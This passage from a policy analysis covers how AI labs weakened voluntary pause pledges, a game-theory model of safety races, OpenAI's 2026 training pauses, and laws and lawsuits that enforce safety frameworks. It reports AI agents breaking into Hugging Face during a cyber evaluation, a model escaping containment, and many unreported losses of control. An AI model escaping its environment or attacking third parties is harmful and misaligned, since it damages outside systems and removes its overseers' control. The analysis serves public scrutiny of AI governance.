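The finding on pause pledges is more reliable than the grades, because anyone can check it by comparing the old policies with the new ones. But it groups together quite different changes. Anthropic deleted a central commitment. OpenAI kept the words "halt further development" but added an exception, which it is not known to have used. According to the institute's reviewers, Google DeepMind "effectively voided" the pause commitments in earlier versions of its policy, and Meta "backslided" on its own pause commitments.

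### Does matching a careless rival do any harm?

The argument for competitor clauses sounds reasonable, because if a rival has already released a model that helps people build weapons, strict filters on another lab's model may only send users to the rival's. Anthropic and OpenAI both say they would loosen their safeguards only where doing so added little to the total risk.

To justify lowering its safeguards in response to a rival, a company would have to establish that the rival's model is as capable as its own, that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and that lowering its own would not matter. Williams and colleagues doubt that a company could know this. Anthropic could not say for certain whether Claude Opus 4 had crossed the company's own threshold, and it would know far less about someone else's model. Rivals may exaggerate their models' abilities in public and keep some safeguards secret.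 A company that overestimates a rival's model or underestimates its safeguards will lower its own protection without good reason.

Even if a company is right about a careless rival, matching it can add risk. More people will use two poorly protected models than one, which matters for harms that grow with the number of users, such as bad medical advice. An attacker may also be able to combine two models with slightly different strengths. If each company accepts slightly more risk than the last, the increases accumulate, and a single defector could trigger several clauses at once. Williams and colleagues point out that a regulator would not let an airline lower its safety standards because a competitor had more fatal crashes.

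These objections are strongest against clauses that a company can use on its own judgment. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) uses a mathematical model to study a different kind of condition. In the model, two companies race for a large prize that goes to whichever finishes first. In each round, a company can be careful, which costs money, or careless, which costs nothing and makes it faster by a factor *s*. Carelessness also brings a probability *p* of a disaster that wipes out the company's winnings.

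In their examples, a careless company moves 1.5 times as fast as a careful one. If the chance of disaster is 50 percent, their formulas give the company these average payoffs per round:

| | Rival is careful | Rival is careless |
|---|---|---|
| Company is careful | 51 | 0.6 |
| Company is careless | 76.2 | 38.5 |

These payoffs make the race a prisoner's dilemma, so promises alone would achieve nothing.

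Whether the companies face this dilemma depends on the risk, *p*. When the prize is large and the race short, both companies do better being careful if *p* is above 1 − 1/*s*. But companies that imitate whoever is doing best will drift into carelessness unless *p* is above 1 − 1/(3*s*). With *s* at 1.5, the dilemma therefore arises when *p* is between 33 and 78 percent. Above that range the danger makes companies careful, and below it both gain from speed.

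Han and colleagues then let the companies make an agreement before the race. It takes effect only if both accept. A company that refuses faces no penalty for being careless. If a company accepts and then cheats, its rival or an outside institution can slow it down, though the rival loses some of its own speed by doing so. They report that commitments backed by sanctions led to socially beneficial outcomes in all the short races they considered. Punishing every careless company would have done worse, because it would also have discouraged speed where the risk was low.

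One strategy in the model is to be careful if the rival has also agreed to be, to be careless otherwise, and to punish cheats. The first two parts amount to a competitor clause, so it is reasonable in principle to make a safety promise conditional on what others do. But the laboratories' rivals have not agreed to anything, and nobody can penalize a company that cheats.

The model simplifies by assuming that cheating is discovered and that a careless company loses only its own winnings in a disaster. A real disaster could kill people who had no stake in the race, so the range of risks in which speed is good for everyone would be smaller than the formulas imply.

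### OpenAI slows down in August 2026

The best evidence that a pause pledge can still matter comes from OpenAI. Its own documents show a different order of events from the one in news reports, which suggested that OpenAI stopped a training run after rating a model "Critical".

In July, during a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI cut off some of its research runs from tools that could execute code or reach the internet. It then tested Astra, an unreleased model that was not involved in the break-in. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out" that Astra was Critical, though it had not yet given the model that rating. It paused only the work on Astra that fell short of new security requirements.

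On 18 August, OpenAI also disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards for its actions, for two weeks on the latest models meant for release. The largest planned run of this kind was still on hold. OpenAI cited the Hugging Face incident and the early results on Astra as its reasons. It had also extended its monitoring, which now used roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the work being monitored.

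OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September. OpenAI released the model two days later, 27 days after the first warning (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026). The company restricted Astra's most powerful cyber tools and acknowledged that this would also hinder some legitimate security work (Axios, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, 2026).

The framework clearly influenced the first step. OpenAI had promised extra safeguards during development for any model it forecast would reach Critical, and Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the framework required the slowdown. OpenAI had defined the danger in advance and acted before the danger was certain, much as Anthropic had done with Claude Opus 4.

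It is harder to say whether OpenAI kept its stricter promise to "halt further development". Some training and evaluation of Astra continued in August under the new controls. OpenAI could argue that the model did not yet have a Critical rating and that suitable safeguards existed by the time it got one. OpenAI had also written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, and on 18 August it was still promising to do so.

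The two-week pause was largely a new decision. The framework did not require OpenAI to suspend training on a whole group of models after a different set had hacked another company. After such a public failure, OpenAI would have had strong reasons to tighten its security even if it had made no pledge.

Outsiders also had to take OpenAI's explanation for the pause on trust. Sceptics quoted by 刘 suggested that a safety pause could become a convenient excuse for a disappointing training run. OpenAI's operating loss had grown to $12.3 billion in the second quarter, so a delay was a sacrifice, though Altman said that it would affect later releases and a new model was still coming soon. The company was also disputing a Financial Times report that it had disbanded its preparedness team in July (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). In September it paused some training again after a model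 escaped from a restricted environment (TechSpot, *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment*).

### From September's statements to Anthropic's delay

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that, over nine hours on 12 September, the leaders of four rival laboratories endorsed a slower pace of development. Amodei first published an essay arguing that companies needed to pace the development of frontier models. Musk then wrote that "Dario is right", Altman agreed, and Hassabis called the direction correct but said the details needed working through.

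None of these statements contained a date or a threshold. Earlier in 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI had backed the option of a pause, but only if well-resourced developers in several countries, including China, stopped together on terms that everyone could verify. Amodei wrote in his essay that democracies could slow down only by as much as American companies led China's. Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Tells OpenAI Staff Company May Slow Cutting-Edge AI Development* noted in August that antitrust rules could also impede the coordination Altman wanted.

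The statements did give critics something to quote. David Sacks, a former Trump official, challenged Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to shape regulation in their own favor.

Eleven weeks later Anthropic did slow down. On 30 November, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had postponed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage of training, by at least six weeks, until January. It would use the time to improve security and alignment. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse. As an experiment, it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay.

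| Slowdown or statement, 2026 | Earlier written pledge behind it |
|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses Astra work that falls short of new security rules, 7 August | Yes, its 2025 framework |
| OpenAI's two-week training pause, disclosed 18 August | Partly; the Hugging Face break-in was the other reason |
| Four laboratories endorse a slower pace, 12 September | None |
| OpenAI pauses some training again, September | None known; it followed a model's escape |
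| Anthropic postpones pretraining, 30 November | None that required it |

If Anthropic had kept its original policy, readers could have checked the delay against it by asking which threshold the next model was about to cross. Version 3 did not require Amodei to name one. His September essay is more likely than the policy to have influenced the delay. He had said publicly that the industry must slow down, so he would have looked foolish if his own company had carried on as before, particularly after Sacks's challenge. This would be a mild case of rhetorical entrapment. But Amodei may simply have believed what he wrote, in which case the same belief led to both the essay and the delay.

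The training delay probably had very little effect on the wider race. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group, estimated in December that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Anthropic was continuing its smaller-scale research, and its rivals had not agreed to wait. The forecast excludes what Anthropic may learn about security in those six weeks, which could matter more than the lost time. But it supports part of Kaplan's February argument, that one company stopping alone benefits the world very little.

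On the day of Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and its president, Greg Brockman. They proposed shared safety standards and limits on how capable superintelligence should become relative to people, but also called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI".

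## Laws that make a published pledge enforceable

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires large AI developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, but it also lets them rewrite those frameworks. Anthropic therefore apparently acted lawfully when it deleted its pause pledge in February 2026, weeks after the requirement took effect.

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. A year before signing it, he had vetoed SB 1047, another bill by state senator Scott Wiener, which would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes. SB 53 instead lets companies decide what precautions to promise. Much of the law codifies practices that major companies already claimed to follow, as Brookings points out, so the main change is the penalty for not following them.

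### What SB 53 requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its heaviest duties apply to "large" developers, which had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), analysts thought when the law passed that only a few models exceeded the computing threshold, including some from OpenAI and xAI. DeepSeek's models were below it, although US government tests had found them far easier to hijack than similar American models.

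California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework. The framework must describe, among other things, how the company sets danger thresholds, reduces risks, uses outside evaluators and protects its model weights. The law sets no maximum for the thresholds and no minimum standard for the protection.

It concentrates on catastrophic risks, meaning that a model could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Large developers must also:

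- publish a report with each new frontier model, summarizing their risk assessments and the part outside evaluators played
- send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally
- report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

The law also protects certain employees who report dangers, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* explains. These protections matter because outsiders can rarely see whether a company has followed its own procedures.

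Developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and large developers may not mislead anyone about whether they are following their frameworks. A statement made in good faith is exempt if it was reasonable in the circumstances. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the state attorney general can sue for it.

### How a sentence becomes a duty

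Suppose a large developer's website contains this sentence: "An outside laboratory will test every new frontier model for biological risks before we release it."

1. Before 2026, a company that skipped the test risked embarrassment, and perhaps a lawsuit for deceiving its customers.
2. SB 53 requires the company to describe its use of outside evaluators, so it puts the sentence in its framework.
3. The company must comply with its framework, so releasing a model without the test is now a violation.
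4. If it then announces that it followed the framework, it may commit a second violation by making a false statement.
5. The attorney general can ask a court for up to $1 million for each.

In this example, the company created the duty to use outside testing by writing "will test"; the legislature never required it. If the company had written "may use outside evaluators where appropriate", it could have released the same model without breaking its pledge or the law.

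The company can also delete the promise. If the change is material, SB 53 gives it 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. On a plain reading, the company could delete the promise on 1 March, release an untested model on 2 March, and publish the new version and its justification on 31 March. The attorney general might argue that a company has to follow the published version until it publishes another, and no court is known to have settled the question. The report released with the model would also have to describe outside evaluators' role, which could alert a careful reader before 31 March.

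Having to justify a change makes it somewhat harder for a company to revise its framework than it was when Google could remove a figure without comment. A notice period would constrain companies more. Lithuania had to wait six months to leave the cluster munitions treaty. If a company had to wait even two months for a change to take effect, it could not rewrite its framework to allow a launch planned for the following week.

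The fines are small for companies of this size. At the revenue rate Anthropic had reached by the end of July 2026, a $1 million fine would equal about eight minutes of sales. If SB 53 changes how such a company behaves, it will probably be because breaches are easier to discover and because customers and investors take a violation of state law more seriously than a broken promise.

### Complaints without a ruling

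In February 2026, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by breaking its own framework with GPT-5.3-Codex. This was the first known accusation under the new law. OpenAI replied by pointing to the safety report it had published with the model, which set out its narrower reading of the disputed rule (Fortune, 2026).

A company accused of making a misleading statement could use the good-faith exemption if it sincerely held a reasonable reading of its own rules. The exemption doesn't cover a failure to comply, so on that charge a court would have to decide what the framework meant, and whether a company may clarify it in another document on the day it releases the model. If it may, a company could easily revise an ambiguous framework by calling the change a clarification.

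In September, the Midas Project made a second accusation, that OpenAI had promised to publish risk assessments, including for loss of control, but had not done so for its Astra models (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). Attorney General Rob Bonta is not known to have made a finding on either complaint, and the Midas Project can't bring a case under SB 53 itself.

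The break-in at Hugging Face revealed a different gap, in which incidents companies must report. State officials said that it did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Most incidents that must be reported under the law involve death, injury or catastrophic harm, and the hundreds of AI agents that broke into Hugging Face caused none of these.

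OpenAI then asked California to strengthen the law, which the company had originally opposed. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) describes the company's proposal that developers monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation. OpenAI defined those incidents narrowly, as conduct that could get past a third party's security and compromise its confidential information. The request is still a real concession, since OpenAI's own agents had just done this. The proposal would also require the same monitoring from OpenAI's rivals, which a voluntary promise would not.

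### The older law against deception

American consumer protection law prohibited deceptive claims long before the first frontier safety frameworks. A company can be liable under this law for advertising a safeguard that doesn't exist, though the law poses little risk to a company that makes no promises about safety.

A lawsuit against Nike established that California's consumer laws can apply to statements about corporate responsibility. Nike had publicly defended conditions in its suppliers' factories, and an activist alleged that the company had lied. In 2002 the California Supreme Court ruled four to three that Nike's statements were commercial speech, so the suit could proceed. The two sides settled the following year, before any court decided whether Nike had told the truth.

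Courts, however, tolerate puffery, meaning praise so general that no reasonable person would rely on it. A federal appeals court used similar reasoning in 2017 when it ruled against investors who had sued Hewlett-Packard, whose chief executive had left after violating the ethics code that the company promoted. The court treated the code as a set of aspirations rather than a guarantee that everyone obeyed it. That was a securities case, but a company accused of breaking a promise to develop AI "responsibly" could make much the same argument.

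Breaking a pledge like "We delete your data after 30 days" is harder to excuse, because someone can check it. In 2012 Facebook settled federal charges over broken privacy promises without paying a fine, but the settlement was a binding order. In 2019 the company agreed to pay $5 billion after the Federal Trade Commission accused it of violating that order. The commission now has an inquiry into OpenAI and other AI developers. Press reports in the fall of 2026 suggested the inquiry would escalate, according to Duball in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*.

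### What the states say OpenAI promised

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack. The first page of Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* lists the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance as grounds, but not SB 53. Bonta may have chosen these grounds because he wants a judge to order OpenAI to change how it tests models, and SB 53 provides mainly for fines.

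The deception claim centers on OpenAI's public assurances that it monitored its models closely and tested them in environments secure enough to contain them. Bonta alleges that these assurances were misleading, that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies", and that it missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped. Other states had already raised the issue. In an August letter to OpenAI, the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026) wrote that the company had never confirmed that its isolated environment was "in fact, secure and isolated".

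Bonta's nuisance claim doesn't depend on any promise. He argues that OpenAI endangered everyone who uses a computer connected to the internet, and he could have argued this even if the company had never mentioned safety.

According to California's complaint, OpenAI acknowledged to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27 incidents (Xinhua, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*). The larger number came out because a state was investigating. An OpenAI spokesman replied that Bonta was singling out the company for a problem every major laboratory has found, and that OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports since the attack (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

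Each proven violation of the Unfair Competition Law carries a penalty of up to $2,500 per defendant. At that maximum, 400 violations would cost as much as SB 53's $1 million penalty, and a court may count thousands of violations when a company has misled many people. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh, at $1,250 per violation.

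The attorneys general of Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in October, mainly alleging that ChatGPT reinforces delusions, gives dangerous medical advice and sometimes encourages people to harm themselves or others. They also accuse OpenAI of misleading consumers about the product's safety, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) quotes a statement by Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, that "OpenAI claims ChatGPT is safe".

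These cases therefore rest partly on what the company said about itself, though more on its assurances to consumers than on its framework for catastrophic risks. Florida took a similar approach in June. The University of Auckland's *Is OpenAI putting profit over public safety?* (2026) describes how the state's complaint opens with a screenshot of OpenAI's parental-control page. OpenAI responds that it has built strong protections for younger users, including parental controls and reminders to take breaks.

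Some of the eight states also want courts to restrict OpenAI's development of self-improving models unless it can show that the models are aligned with human values. If a judge agreed, the order would impose a version of the pause pledges that laboratories have been weakening. No court is known to have ruled on any of these lawsuits, and the states are still far from winning such an order. The threat is still serious, since Meta had recently agreed to an $18 billion settlement over children's safety, according to Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*.

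### Promises made at a founding

When OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015, it also promised to develop AI for the benefit of humanity. Charity law can make a purpose like this enforceable. According to a petition to California's attorney general from the San Francisco Foundation and others, the law treats the assets of a nonprofit organized for charitable purposes as held in trust for those purposes, and the attorney general has to protect them.

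Elon Musk, an early donor, sued to challenge OpenAI's conversion into a more conventional company. OpenAI replied that Musk was trying to "usurp" the authority of the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who had approved the new structure in October 2025 (Swift, 2025, *OpenAI says Musk seeks to usurp states' authority over for-profit transition*). This argument is about who may enforce a founding promise, and it does not deny that someone can. The attorneys general were not parties to Musk's case, so a judgment in it would not settle what they may demand of OpenAI.

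A month before approving OpenAI's conversion, two officials wrote to its board that its charitable mission required it to deploy AI safely, and that their offices would enforce this (MLex, 2025). As conditions of approval, OpenAI accepted that directors would consider only the mission when deciding safety questions, and that a safety committee could halt a model's release. The founding promise was too broad to specify when OpenAI should stop, but it gave the officials the power to withhold an approval the company badly wanted, and they used that power to get more exact terms.

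### New York and the European Union

New York and Illinois have followed California in requiring safety frameworks and incident reports, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, and later amendments brought it closer to California's SB 53. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, and fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

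The European Union combines a voluntary code of practice with a binding law. Its AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the code, published the month before, sets out one way to meet them. Companies may refuse to sign, as Meta did, but must then show by other means that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, and OpenAI (2025) asked California to treat signing the code as compliance with the state's own rules.

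The European Commission gained the power to fine these developers on 2 August 2026. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with revenue of $20 billion could owe $600 million, or 600 times California's maximum for a single violation.

Signatories to the code also make something close to a pause pledge, promising to go ahead with a model only if they judge its systemic risks (roughly, its large-scale dangers) to be acceptable. Anthropic so still had a similar promise in Europe after deleting its own in February 2026. But each company sets its own criteria for "acceptable", so the European promise is much less exact than Anthropic's original one.

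### Do companies promise less once promises are enforceable?

Enforcement could leave the public with weaker promises than before. If a sentence in a pledge could cost a company $1 million, its lawyers have a reason to change "will" to "may." Bonta's lawsuit adds to that incentive, because the deception claim against OpenAI would be weaker if the company had said less about its test environments.

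The dates of known changes to frameworks allow a rough test.

| Change | When | Status of SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI adds a competitor clause | April 2025 | Not yet passed |
| xAI replaces a firm promise to notify law enforcement with "may" | August 2025 | Not yet passed |
| Google removes the figure from its threshold for AI research | September 2025 | Passed and signed that month |
| Anthropic drops its pause pledge | February 2026 | In force |
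| Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI publish or update fuller frameworks | By July 2026 | In force |

Most of the weakening came before SB 53 took effect, when breaking a framework carried no special penalty. Competition and approaching thresholds explain the weakening at least as well as fear of fines does. But companies could anticipate the law, and xAI and Google made their changes after the European code had appeared, so they may have been preparing for enforcement.

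The timing of Anthropic's deletion fits the objection better than the other evidence does. Its leaders gave other reasons, mainly that rivals were not stopping, and the company had publicly supported SB 53 before it passed. A fine equal to a few minutes of revenue is also unlikely to have made Anthropic abandon a central promise, though a public finding that it had broken the law might have worried it more.

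The fuller frameworks of 2026 are evidence that legal duties can make companies write more, at least about subjects they had left out. A company that must describe its thresholds to the state can make them vaguer but can't leave them out. The American Enterprise Institute's report defends mandatory transparency for this reason, calling it the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. A longer framework may still contain fewer firm promises, and counting how often "will" and "may" appear in each version would be a better test than comparing dates.

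Even if enforcement makes companies promise less, the public may gain. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a laboratory promises to hold back a dangerous model for six months but has only a 5 percent chance of doing so. That promise produces an average delay of 0.3 months. A promise to wait one month for an outside test, with a 90 percent chance of being kept, produces an average delay of 0.9 months. Customers and rival laboratories can also plan around the shorter promise because it will probably be kept.

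An average can mislead here, because the six-month delay might matter most for the one model that was dangerous, and a month might not be enough to make that model safe. The modest promise also has to be kept. In September, the Midas Project complained that OpenAI had broken a promise of this kind, to publish an assessment. If the complaint is correct, OpenAI broke the promise even though a law backed it.
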